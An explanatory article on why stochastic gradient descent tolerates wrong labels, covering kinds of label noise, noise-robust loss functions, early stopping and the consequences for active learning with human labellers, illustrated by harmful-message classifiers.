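# Why stochastic gradient descent tolerates wrong labels, and what this means for active learning from human feedback

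## What are label noise, stochastic gradient descent and active learning?

Label noise is any difference between the labels in a set of training data and the correct labels. It is common wherever people supply the labels. Suppose a company wants to filter harmful messages. It pays people to label messages as harmful or harmless, then uses the labeled messages to train a classifier, a program that predicts the label for messages nobody has read. Some of the labels are wrong, and the training procedure cannot distinguish them from the correct ones.

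*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter of this sort built by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The team wrote detailed definitions for its labellers, held regular sessions on borderline messages and audited samples of the labels. Some examples were still mislabelled. To find them, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. The team flagged messages where the prediction contradicted the human label, and auditors checked a random portion of them. If more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, people relabelled the whole flagged set.

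Whether all this is worth the money depends on how much harm the wrong labels do. In one test, the team added machine-written examples with unreliable labels, twice as many as the existing labelled set contained, and the classifier got worse. But machine-written messages differ from real ones in more than their labels, so the test does not isolate the effect of the wrong labels.

### Stochastic gradient descent

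The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The simplest version adds up weighted features of a message to get a score s, then converts s into a probability that the message is harmful, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a far more complex function, but people train them in much the same way.

The loss, ℓ, is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. For classification, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. Nalisnick (2023), in *Machine Learning Under Human Guidance*, derives this loss, commonly called cross-entropy, from the likelihood of the data. The loss is 0.01 if the model gave the label a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so moving the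 parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over millions of messages before every small move would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a batch instead, a few examples drawn at random, and updates the parameters by

θ_new = θ_old − γ × (1/B) × Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ_old)

The sum runs over the B examples in the batch, where xᵢ is a message and yᵢ is its label. The learning rate γ is a small number that sets the length of the step.

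Suppose a model has two features, the number of insults and the number of friendly words, with parameters θ = (1, −1). If a batch contains one message with two insults and one friendly word, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the message is harmful. The gradient is the gap, prediction minus label, times the features. If the labeller marked the message harmful, the gradient is −0.27 × (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters become (1.05, −0.97) and the probability rises to 0.76. If the labeller marked the same message harmless by mistake, the gap is 0.73, the parameters become (0.85, −1.07), and the probability falls to 0.65. The wrong label moves the parameters in the opposite direction and nearly three times as far, because the model already leaned towards the right answer.

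Drawing a batch also introduces error, because a handful of messages never represents the whole collection exactly. Mussmann and Liang (2018) explain in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* that when the draw is random, the gradient on the drawn examples equals, on average, the gradient over the whole population. One step may go in a poor direction, but many steps together still go the right way. Random mistakes in the labels largely cancel for a related reason, though mistakes that follow a pattern may not.

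### Kinds of label noise

We write η(x) for the probability that the label of message x is wrong. Researchers distinguish kinds of label noise by their restrictions on η(x), and these kinds can be ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a learner.

Under symmetric noise, η(x) is the same number η for every message, and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. With c classes, each wrong class receives a share of η/(c − 1), as defined in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A labeller who hits the wrong key on one message in twenty, whatever the message contains, produces this kind of noise. Theorists call the two-class version random classification noise. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues write in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) that researchers commonly consider it unrealistic.

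Class-conditional noise has an error rate that depends only on the true class. Labellers might miss many harmful messages but seldom flag a harmless one, or the reverse. Automated labellers' error rates can also differ between classes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, labelled 1.25 million comments posted under online news articles. Measured against the reference labels, it caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest. Because toxic comments are a small minority in that collection, the published rates imply that only a little over a fifth of the flagged comments were toxic. The overall error rate, about 20%, doesn't show this. OpenAI's auditors had a similar problem. Harmful messages were so rare that a labeller could agree with the auditors almost every time by marking everything harmless. The auditors therefore chose messages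 to check from those that people had labelled harmful and those that the model scored above 50%.

Both of these models give every message in a class the same chance of getting a wrong label, a limitation that *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out. In instance-dependent noise, that chance can vary from message to message within a class. For example, an open threat might get the wrong label 1% of the time, and a sarcastic insult 30% of the time.

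Label noise is called Massart noise if η(x) stays under a fixed ceiling below 1/2 for every message. The right label is then the likelier one for each message, so a majority vote among enough independent labellers would settle every case. With one label per message, finding the right classifier can still be very hard, more because of the computation than the number of examples needed. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that until fairly recently nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could reach even 49% error in learning linear classifiers when the ceiling was 1%. A 2019 algorithm brought the error down to roughly the ceiling. These results allow for any arrangement of messages, however awkward. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) notes that efficient methods were already known for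 tidier data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere.

Under Tsybakov noise, the error probability η(x) can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, provided that few messages are that bad. Formally, for every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of messages with η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t is at most A × t^b, where A and b are constants. With A = 1 and b = 1, at most 10% of messages may have an error probability of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% may reach 0.49. One would expect such noise near the decision boundary, where harmless messages pass into harmful ones. A remark like "somebody should teach him a lesson" sits close to that boundary, and labellers may split almost evenly over it. A smaller b permits more such messages, and Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the number of labels any algorithm needs grows exponentially in 1/b.

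A systematic error is one that labellers make predictably on some kind of message. Labellers who do not know a dialect may take friendly banter for abuse, and on those messages η(x) can exceed 1/2. Adding labellers then makes the majority label less accurate. If five people each err independently with probability 0.7, their majority is wrong 84% of the time, compared with 16% when each errs with probability 0.3. Nalisnick describes a case with one expert and four incompetent labellers who agree with one another. Any consensus-based method will treat the expert as the outlier, and he considers this nearly impossible to prevent without an outside signal of quality.

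Adversarial noise is the worst case, in which an adversary may flip any labels it likes, up to a small fixed fraction of the total. For example, a group of activists could sign up as labellers and mark criticism of their cause as harmful. No amount of data guarantees finding the correct classifier. If the adversary can flip 5% of the labels, and two classifiers disagree on 5% of messages, the adversary can make the data fit the wrong one perfectly. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) explains that Massart noise is a special case of adversarial noise, and that symmetric two-class noise is a special case of Massart noise.

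Real data sets are likely to mix several of these. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) objects that the class-conditional and instance-dependent models assume a single process behind all the labels, whereas crowdsourced labels come from many people, who may not be equally careful or honest.

### Active learning

In ordinary training, people label a random sample. This works poorly when the class of interest is rare. In OpenAI's traffic, for example, 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would contain about four that did. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people label.

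Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, distinguishes several settings. In pool-based active learning, the learner has a large, usually fixed collection of unlabelled examples, ranks all of them and requests labels for the highest-ranked. In stream-based active learning, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to request a label or discard the example. The stream-based setting suits devices with little memory. The pool-based setting is dominant, according to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026).

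The commonest rule for choosing is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, introduced under that name. It goes as follows:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled example in the pool.
3. Pick the examples about which it is least certain, which with two classes means those with a probability nearest 0.5.
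4. Have a person label them, retrain on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

When examples arrive in a stream, the learner replaces the ranking with a threshold and requests a label whenever the score lies within some distance r of zero. With more than two classes, "least certain" can mean the lowest probability for the top class, the smallest gap between the top two probabilities, or the highest entropy of the whole distribution. All three criteria pick the same example when there are only two classes.

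Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 newswire headlines, using ten topics that each covered less than half a percent of the headlines. Each run began with three positive examples and added four labels at a time for 249 rounds, for a total of about a thousand labels. They reported that uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels than its rivals to be equally effective. The labels were looked up in the existing news categories rather than supplied by a person during the run. Settles gives an example with a more modest gain, in which a classifier separates baseball articles from hockey articles. After 30 new labels, it reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random choice.

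Practical systems often combine selection methods. OpenAI's team sent its labellers some random messages, some that the current model scored as likely harmful, and some with scores nearest 0.5. The team found up to 22 times as many examples of the rare kinds of harmful message.

People use active learning mostly to reduce the cost of labelling. Settles cites an estimate that marking up the individual sounds in a speech recording takes 400 times as long as the recording itself. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Among those who had run short of labelled data, 94% still called it a limiting factor, and 87% of the active-learning users gave reducing labelling costs as their main reason. The survey recruited heavily among people who had published on active learning, so it probably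 makes the method look better than it is. Expert time is even scarcer. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a second-hand account of work at Google, describes a loop in which a language model labels a large pool first and human experts see only the confusing cases near the boundary. Labelling harmful content also puts a strain on the labellers, which *REAL* (2023) gives as a reason to ask them for fewer labels.

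Wrong labels could well do more damage in active learning than in ordinary training, because an active learner has few labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a set of 100,000 still has 90,000 correct labels to counter the errors, but in a set of 30, three wrong labels near the decision boundary may be enough to move it.

Active learning also tends to request labels for the hardest cases. A classifier is least certain near its own decision boundary, so once that boundary lies close to the true one, it selects messages for which η(x) may approach 1/2. Settles observes that some examples are difficult for both people and machines, and the active-learning users surveyed by Romberg and colleagues named hard cases as their most pronounced obstacle. An early classifier will also be unsure about many messages that any person could judge easily. But because the selected messages are no longer a random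 sample, the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

Lewis and Gale describe an early theoretical result in which the error falls exponentially with the number of labels requested, but they note that it assumes noise-free data. *One Loop, Two Gains* still lists sensitivity to noisy labels among the weaknesses of uncertainty-based selection. Anyone who pays for labels therefore needs to know which mistakes average out during training, how many extra labels that requires, and which mistakes remain in the model no matter how many labels they add.

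## Why do random wrong labels cancel out?

Random wrong labels push the parameters in conflicting directions, so their effects largely cancel over many examples, while correct labels push consistently in the same direction. With some losses, the noise shortens the average step without changing its direction. Cross-entropy behaves this way only while the model still gives every class about the same probability. Later in training, the noise changes the probabilities the model learns, but the correct class usually still gets the highest probability.

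### Two classes

Write the label as y = +1 for a harmful message and y = −1 for a harmless one. Under symmetric noise, the labeller records the opposite label with probability η, so the average recorded label is

(1 − η) × y + η × (−y) = (1 − 2η) × y

At η = 0.2, a harmful message has an average label of 0.6 instead of 1. At η = 0.5, the average is zero for every message, so the labels carry no information.

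The unhinged loss (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*) is ℓ = 1 − y × s, where s is the model's score. Its gradient, −y × ∇s, is proportional to the label. Replacing the label with its average gives −(1 − 2η) × y × ∇s, the clean gradient multiplied by (1 − 2η). This factor is the same for every message, so the gradient over the whole collection shrinks by the same factor and keeps its direction.

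Label noise shrinks only part of the cross-entropy gradient. The gradient with respect to the score is the prediction minus the label, or p − 1/2 − y/2 in the ±1 notation. Noise shrinks the y/2 term on average, but p − 1/2 does not change because it does not contain the label.

For the harmful message in the earlier example, the gap was −0.27 with a correct label and 0.73 with a wrong one. If one label in five is wrong, the average gap is 0.8 × (−0.27) + 0.2 × 0.73 = −0.07. The average step still raises the probability, but at about a quarter of the speed it would with clean labels, compared with 60% for the unhinged loss. The average gradient is zero when the probability reaches 0.8, and above that it pushes the probability back down. The model ends up predicting how often labellers will mark such a message as harmful, which is 80% of the time.

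### More than two classes

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues worked out the average loss for m classes. For each correctly labelled example, they added α examples with labels drawn uniformly from all m classes. A random label is correct with probability 1/m, so the noise rate is η = α(m − 1)/(m(1 + α)). With ten classes and α = 10, 82% of the labels are wrong.

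Averaged over an unlimited batch, the cross-entropy is proportional to

H_α = −log ŷ_true − (α/m) × Σ log ŷ_k

Here ŷ_k is the probability the model assigns to class k, and the sum runs over all m classes. Rolnick and colleagues call this the noisy loss function. Training on it imitates the effect of random labels without using any.

To see which way H_α pushes the model, we need its gradient. A network first computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total to get probabilities. The gradient of −log ŷ_k with respect to the logits is ŷ − e_k, where ŷ is the list of probabilities and e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Writing e for the list that marks the true class, the terms of H_α add up to

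∇H_α = (ŷ − e) + α(ŷ − 1/m)

The term ŷ − e is the clean gradient. The term α(ŷ − 1/m) comes from the random labels and pulls every probability towards 1/m, whatever the true class. Dividing their sum by 1 + α gives the average gradient per label, ŷ − q, where q = (e + α/m)/(1 + α). Since q is the distribution of the noisy labels, the average gradient pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of those labels.

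An untrained network gives each class a probability near 1/m, so the noise term is close to zero and the gradient per label is the clean gradient divided by 1 + α. The noise term matters later in training. With ten classes and α = 10, for example, the right class receives 18% of the labels and each wrong class 9%. If the network already gives the right class a probability of 50%, clean labels would raise it, but the noisy labels on average lower it towards 18%.

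### Does noise turn the gradient?

Rolnick and colleagues write that, for large batches, increasing α is "merely decreasing the magnitude of the true gradient, rather than altering its direction". The formula supports this only when the model's outputs are close to uniform.

Wrong labels can change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a two-class model has one parameter for each of two harmful messages, and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95 of being harmful. The clean gradient is (−0.5, −0.05), so both parameters should rise. With 20% of the labels wrong, the average gradient is (−0.3, +0.15). The 0.5 prediction still rises, but more slowly, while the 0.95 prediction falls. The gradient's direction has changed by about 32 degrees.

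As evidence, Rolnick and colleagues trained a small network on H_α and found that its accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, did not fall as α grew. But accuracy measures only whether the network ranks the right class first. A network could be just as accurate even if the noise changed the direction of its gradient and flattened its predicted probabilities, so the result cannot confirm the remark.

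*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) proves that any loss is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part that adds up to a constant over all the classes. This split is unique up to constants. For cross-entropy, the label-dependent part is linear in the logits and its gradient is 1/m − e. Symmetric noise shrinks this part but doesn't change the label-free part. The label-free part has zero gradient when the logits are equal, so the paper calls cross-entropy "locally symmetric" there.

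### The most common label wins

Suppose a share p_k of the examples that look like x truly belong to class k. Under symmetric noise, the share with the recorded label k is

q_k = η/(m − 1) + (1 − ηm/(m − 1)) × p_k

If the factor in front of p_k is positive, a larger p_k gives a larger q_k, so the classes keep their order. The factor is positive when η is below (m − 1)/m, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Written in terms of the dilution ratio α, the factor is 1/(1 + α), so no finite number of random labels makes it zero. With ten classes and α = 100, the right class still receives 10.9% of the labels, while each wrong class receives 9.9%.

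*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal guarantee of this. If a classifier's probabilities converge to the noisy label frequencies as the data grow, its top answer eventually becomes as accurate as the best possible classifier's. Earlier work had proved such convergence for several kinds of neural network under suitable settings. The guarantee is for unlimited data, so it doesn't specify how many labels a real project needs.

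It also needs a model flexible enough to match those frequencies. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that, for a broad family of convex losses including two-class cross-entropy, symmetric noise can reduce some linear classifiers to random guessing. A linear model cannot adjust each message's probability separately, so when the label-free term pulls down a very high score, it also moves parameters that other messages depend on. Van Rooyen and colleagues also say that strong regularisation, a heavy penalty on large parameters, makes most standard methods robust again. This fits the gradient formula, because the penalty keeps the outputs near uniform, where noise mostly shortens the step.

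The limit of (m − 1)/m also assumes the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If all the errors for one class go to a single wrong class, the right label is no longer the most common once 50% of that class's labels are wrong, however many classes there are.

With two classes, unequal error rates move the decision boundary even when both rates are below 50%. Say labellers miss 40% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Messages then get the label "harmful" more often than "harmless" only if their true chance of being harmful exceeds 80%, so a message with a 70% chance is more often marked harmless. Priebe and colleagues quote Lugosi's result that such noise can multiply the lowest achievable error by 1 + 2|η₁ − η₀|/(1 − 2 max(η₁, η₀)), where η₁ and η₀ are the error rates for the two classes. Here that factor is 4. If the classes were perfectly separable, the lowest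 achievable error would be zero even with this noise.

The model learns the most common label even when that label is wrong. If labellers mistake the dialect banter described earlier for abuse 70% of the time, then 1 − 2η is −0.4, and the average gradient of the unhinged loss pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With cross-entropy, the model settles on a 70% probability that the banter is harmful.

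### Taking the top answer and sampling an answer

The argument so far assumes that the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose labellers mark 20% of handwritten 1s as 7s, and a network fits these frequencies exactly. For a typical 1, it assigns a probability of 80% to 1 and 20% to 7. If it always gives the most probable answer, it answers 1 every time, so the noise does no harm. If it instead draws its answer at random from these probabilities, it answers 7 for about 20% of the 1s, which matches the labellers' error rate.

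This matters for language models, which usually produce text by sampling. A common adjustment is to lower the temperature setting, which makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales them to add up to one. The chance of a 7 falls from 20% to about 6%. But this would also suppress correct answers that are less common.

Noise also affects any system that uses the probability itself. With 20% symmetric noise, a perfectly fitted model never outputs a probability of harm above 0.8. A filter that deletes messages only above 0.9 would therefore delete nothing, even though the model ranks every message correctly. If the company knows the noise rate η, it can recover the true probability from the model's output q as (q − η)/(1 − 2η), which turns an output of 0.8 into 1.

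### How many more labels does noise require?

We can estimate the right label for one kind of message by averaging n noisy labels. The average is centred on (1 − 2η)y, and chance variation around it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If noise halves the signal, the chance variation must also halve to keep the estimate equally reliable, which takes four times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

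| Noise rate η | Signal left, 1 − 2η | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

Such a table can guide spending on labels. If careful labellers are wrong 5% of the time and hurried ones 30%, a careful label is worth about five hurried ones, so hurried labels save money only if each costs less than a fifth as much as a careful one.

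The same rule holds for choosing among whole classifiers. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents the classic argument by Angluin and Laird. A classifier disagrees with a noisy label either because the classifier is wrong and the label right, or because the classifier is right and the label wrong. If its true error rate is R, its disagreement rate is

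(1 − η) × R + η × (1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η) × R

The best classifier therefore still has the lowest disagreement rate, but the gaps between classifiers are narrower. At η = 0.3, classifiers with true error rates of 2% and 10% disagree with 30.8% and 34% of the labels. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 3.2, so detecting it takes a larger sample.

Angluin and Laird's theorem gives a sufficient number of labels for a finite list of N classifiers, provided one of them is perfect:

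n ≥ 2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η_b)²)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier with the fewest disagreements then has a true error rate below ε. The user must supply η_b, an upper limit on the noise rate. For 1,000 classifiers, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 53,000 labels if η_b = 0.3 and 848,000 if η_b = 0.45. Setting the limit higher than necessary can therefore greatly increase the number of labels needed. Diochnos explains that the user can get a better limit from the data, because a perfect classifier's disagreement rate is exactly η. The lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is therefore an estimate of the noise rate.

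A better algorithm cannot remove the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that every learner needs at least on the order of d/((1 − 2η)² × ε) labels in the worst case, where d measures how rich the set of possible classifiers is. The bound holds even for a quantum computer that receives its examples in superposition.

If there are α random labels for every clean one, the average signal per label falls to 1/(1 + α) of its clean value, so the total number of labels needed should grow roughly as (1 + α)². Rolnick and colleagues' results on handwritten digits come close to this. To reach 90% accuracy, their network needed 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000, an increase by a factor of 23, compared with the predicted 21.5.

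### Why larger batches and smaller steps help

Cancellation needs many labels, and a single batch may not contain enough. With the unhinged loss and a batch of messages that are all of one kind, the step goes the wrong way only if wrong labels outnumber right ones. When η = 0.3, this happens 30% of the time in a batch of one and under 2% of the time in a batch of 25.

Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the effective batch size. By the reasoning behind the table, B noisy labels give about as reliable a direction as (1 − 2η)² × B clean ones. A batch of 128 labels is equivalent to about 20 clean labels at η = 0.3, and to only one or two at η = 0.45. In their experiments, training withstood noise better with batches of 256 than with batches of 32.

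A smaller learning rate has a similar effect to a larger batch. If the learning rate is a tenth as large, the parameters barely change over ten steps, so those steps add up to nearly the same movement as one full step on a batch ten times the size. Right labels in one batch can then offset wrong labels in another. If the rate is too high, each noisy batch moves the model a long way before the others can correct it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rolnick and colleagues found that training at the best learning rate for clean labels became unstable once they added noise.

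Both remedies take computing time, and neither adds information, because a wrong label pushes the model in the same wrong direction every time training returns to it. Only the labels of similar examples can cancel its effect, and this can fail in a large network, which can memorise examples one at a time.

### Losses designed to tolerate noise

Since the label-free part of cross-entropy causes the distortion, one could choose a loss without it. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss L symmetric if its values for all m possible labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts. (The word describes the loss here, and has nothing to do with how the noise is spread.) Under symmetric noise, the average loss is then

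noisy loss = Cη/(m − 1) + (1 − ηm/(m − 1)) × clean loss

The right label contributes (1 − η)L to the expected noisy loss. The wrong labels split the remaining probability η equally and their losses add up to C − L, so together they contribute η(C − L)/(m − 1). Since C is constant, the gradient of the noisy loss is the clean gradient times 1 − ηm/(m − 1), which is again 1/(1 + α). For these losses, Rolnick and colleagues' remark about direction is therefore exactly true at every stage of training.

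The best-known example is mean absolute error, which for a softmax network equals 2 − 2ŷ_label, where ŷ_label is the probability the network gives the recorded label. Its values over all m labels add up to the constant 2m − 2. The total for cross-entropy is not constant, because it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

Ghosh and colleagues tested both losses on handwritten digits. With clean labels, networks reached 99.4% accuracy when trained with cross-entropy and 99.2% with mean absolute error. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy fell to 58.9% with cross-entropy but only to 98.0% with mean absolute error. The cross-entropy networks went on to fit individual wrong labels. The ordering argument, by which the right class stays first under either loss, therefore didn't apply to them, because it assumes that the network learns label frequencies.

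The guarantee is weaker when the noise rate varies between examples. Ghosh and colleagues prove full tolerance only if some classifier achieves zero loss on clean data and the noise rate η(x) is below (m − 1)/m for every example. If the best classifier has a clean loss of ρ instead of zero, the clean loss after training on noisy labels can rise to ρ/(1 − mη_max/(m − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate for any example. With two classes and η_max = 0.4, the clean loss can be as high as 5ρ.

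The drawback of mean absolute error is slow learning. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained networks with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while mean absolute error never got beyond 38.29% in 2,000 passes.

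They explain this by saying that mean absolute error treats every example equally, while cross-entropy concentrates on difficult ones. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeat the explanation in *Active Negative Loss*, but *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) disputes it, and the gradients with respect to the logits show why. The gradient of mean absolute error is that of cross-entropy multiplied by the probability the model gives the recorded label (and by a constant), so an example whose label looks improbable to the model has very little influence. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that with a hundred classes this probability starts at about 0.01, so training starts very slowly. Mean absolute error suppresses correct labels that the model has not yet learned as well as wrong ones, because both look improbable to the model.

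Zhang and Sabuncu propose a compromise, the loss (1 − ŷ_label^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error up to a constant factor. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ŷ_label^q. At q = 0.7, a label the model gives a probability of 0.01 keeps about 4% of its cross-entropy weight, compared with 1% at q = 1. For q below 1, the loss is not exactly symmetric, so the noise can again shift the solution, though by a bounded amount.

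Other designs keep exact symmetry. Ye and colleagues review a method that divides any loss by its total over all labels, which makes it symmetric but again leaves networks undertrained. They add a second term that concentrates on examples the network has already learned. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead blend mean absolute error with a multi-class version of the unhinged loss. They prove that this version is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, their blend avoided most of the undertraining, reaching 74.0% accuracy compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy and 16.7% for mean absolute error alone. With 40% symmetric noise, the blend reached 65.9% and cross-entropy 47.8%.

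Their results are less clear when labels flip towards similar classes. At a 40% rate of such errors, with the learning rate lowered gradually, cross-entropy scored 45.5% on CIFAR-100 and the blend 42.0%. When the team instead held the learning rate constant for 95% of training and then divided it by ten, cross-entropy scored 49.1% and the blend 65.0%. For these errors, the benefit of a symmetric loss depended heavily on the learning-rate schedule, which the proofs do not cover.

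## Why does a large network not simply memorise the wrong labels?

A large network can memorise wrong labels, and usually does if training goes on long enough. But it tends to first learn the patterns that many examples share, so stopping early can avoid most of the damage.

The cancellation argument averages over all the labels an example might have received, but in real training each example often has only one label, which is reused on every pass through the data.

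In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained a network of about 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 images. The network fitted all the random labels and scored 9.8% on new images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The team used the same training settings as for the true labels, and training took longer by only a small factor. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d features each.

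The same CIFAR-10 network scored about 86% on new images when trained on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is puzzling. If training could reach only simple rules, the network would have a high training error on random labels. It doesn't, so limited capacity cannot explain why it generalises from true labels.

### Shared patterns come first

Part of the reason is that a network tends to learn patterns shared by many examples before it memorises individual labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data from a different random starting point. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if it was learning patterns that cover only some examples. With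 random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When the team randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures when small networks learn the true classes and when they memorise the wrong labels. After five passes through the training data, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples at a noise rate of 20%, and for 83% at a noise rate of 80%. At that stage they reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked between passes three and six, and memorisation began around passes ten to twelve. After 200 passes, the networks reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels.

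*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) reports that a larger network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, also learned the correct labels before memorising the wrong ones. The paper explains this through the gradient, where an example's pull on the weights grows with the gap between the network's prediction and the label. At first the gaps are all about the same size, so the correct labels dominate because there are more of them. As the network learns, the gaps shrink for correct labels and grow for wrong ones, so each wrong label pulls harder than each correct one. For similar harmful messages with one label in five wrong, the pulls of the correct and wrong labels balance, as before, when the network gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8.

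A model that could use only the features these messages share would stop there. A large network can also use whatever distinguishes one message from another, and the gap of 0.8 on each mislabelled message keeps pushing it to do so. Liu and colleagues prove that both stages occur even in a linear classifier, for two tight clouds of points with somewhat fewer features than examples, so early learning is not unique to deep networks.

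### A worked example

Suppose a training set has ten harmful messages. A labeller correctly marks nine of them +1 but marks the tenth −1 by mistake. All ten contain an insult, so the first feature is 1 for each. Only the tenth contains a certain rare word, which appears once. The second feature is the count of that word minus its average over the ten messages, which gives 0.9 for the tenth message and −0.1 for the others. A message's score is θ₁ times the first feature plus θ₂ times the second, and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label, averaged over the ten messages.

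The first feature is the strong direction in the data, with a mean square of 1. The second is the weak direction, with a mean square of 0.09. Since the two are uncorrelated, gradient descent on the whole set fits each one separately. After t steps from zero, the share of a direction still unfitted is

(1 − γ × mean square)^t

The only exact fit to all ten labels is θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = −2. With a learning rate γ of 0.5, each step removes half of the remaining distance to that fit in the strong direction, but only 4.5% in the weak one.

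| Steps | θ₁ | θ₂ | Score of the nine correctly labelled messages | Score of the mislabelled message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.78 | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 13 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0.80 | −1.80 | 0.98 | −0.82 |
| 100 | 0.80 | −1.98 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

After five steps, the model has fitted 97% of the strong direction and 21% of the weak one, and it still correctly classes the mislabelled message as harmful. From step 13 onward, it misclassifies the message.

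More data widens this window. With 999 correctly labelled messages and the one mistake, the model still learns the strong direction in about five steps, but it needs about 1,400 steps before its output for the mislabelled message turns negative. Arpit and colleagues similarly found that adding examples lengthened the time networks needed to reach a perfect fit much more for noisy data than for real data.

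Even the fully fitted model does well on most new messages, because it errs only on those containing the rare word. The harm therefore depends on how common that word is. But the arithmetic would be the same if the label had been right and the rare word had really made the tenth message harmless, so stopping early discards true exceptions along with mistakes.

### A theorem about early stopping

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a result of this kind for neural networks. Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and Δ is the smallest gap between two of these numbers. The theorem assumes that:

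- the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, and all the points in a cluster truly belong to one class;
- at most a share Δ/8 of the labels in any cluster are wrong;
- the network has one hidden layer, wide enough relative to K, with a smooth activation function and random starting weights;
- training adjusts only that layer, by gradient descent on the squared loss over the whole data set.

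After a certain number of steps, the network very probably gives the right class for every point in every cluster, including the mislabelled training points. That number is at most of order K when the cluster centres are well spread out. The required network width does not depend on the number of examples.

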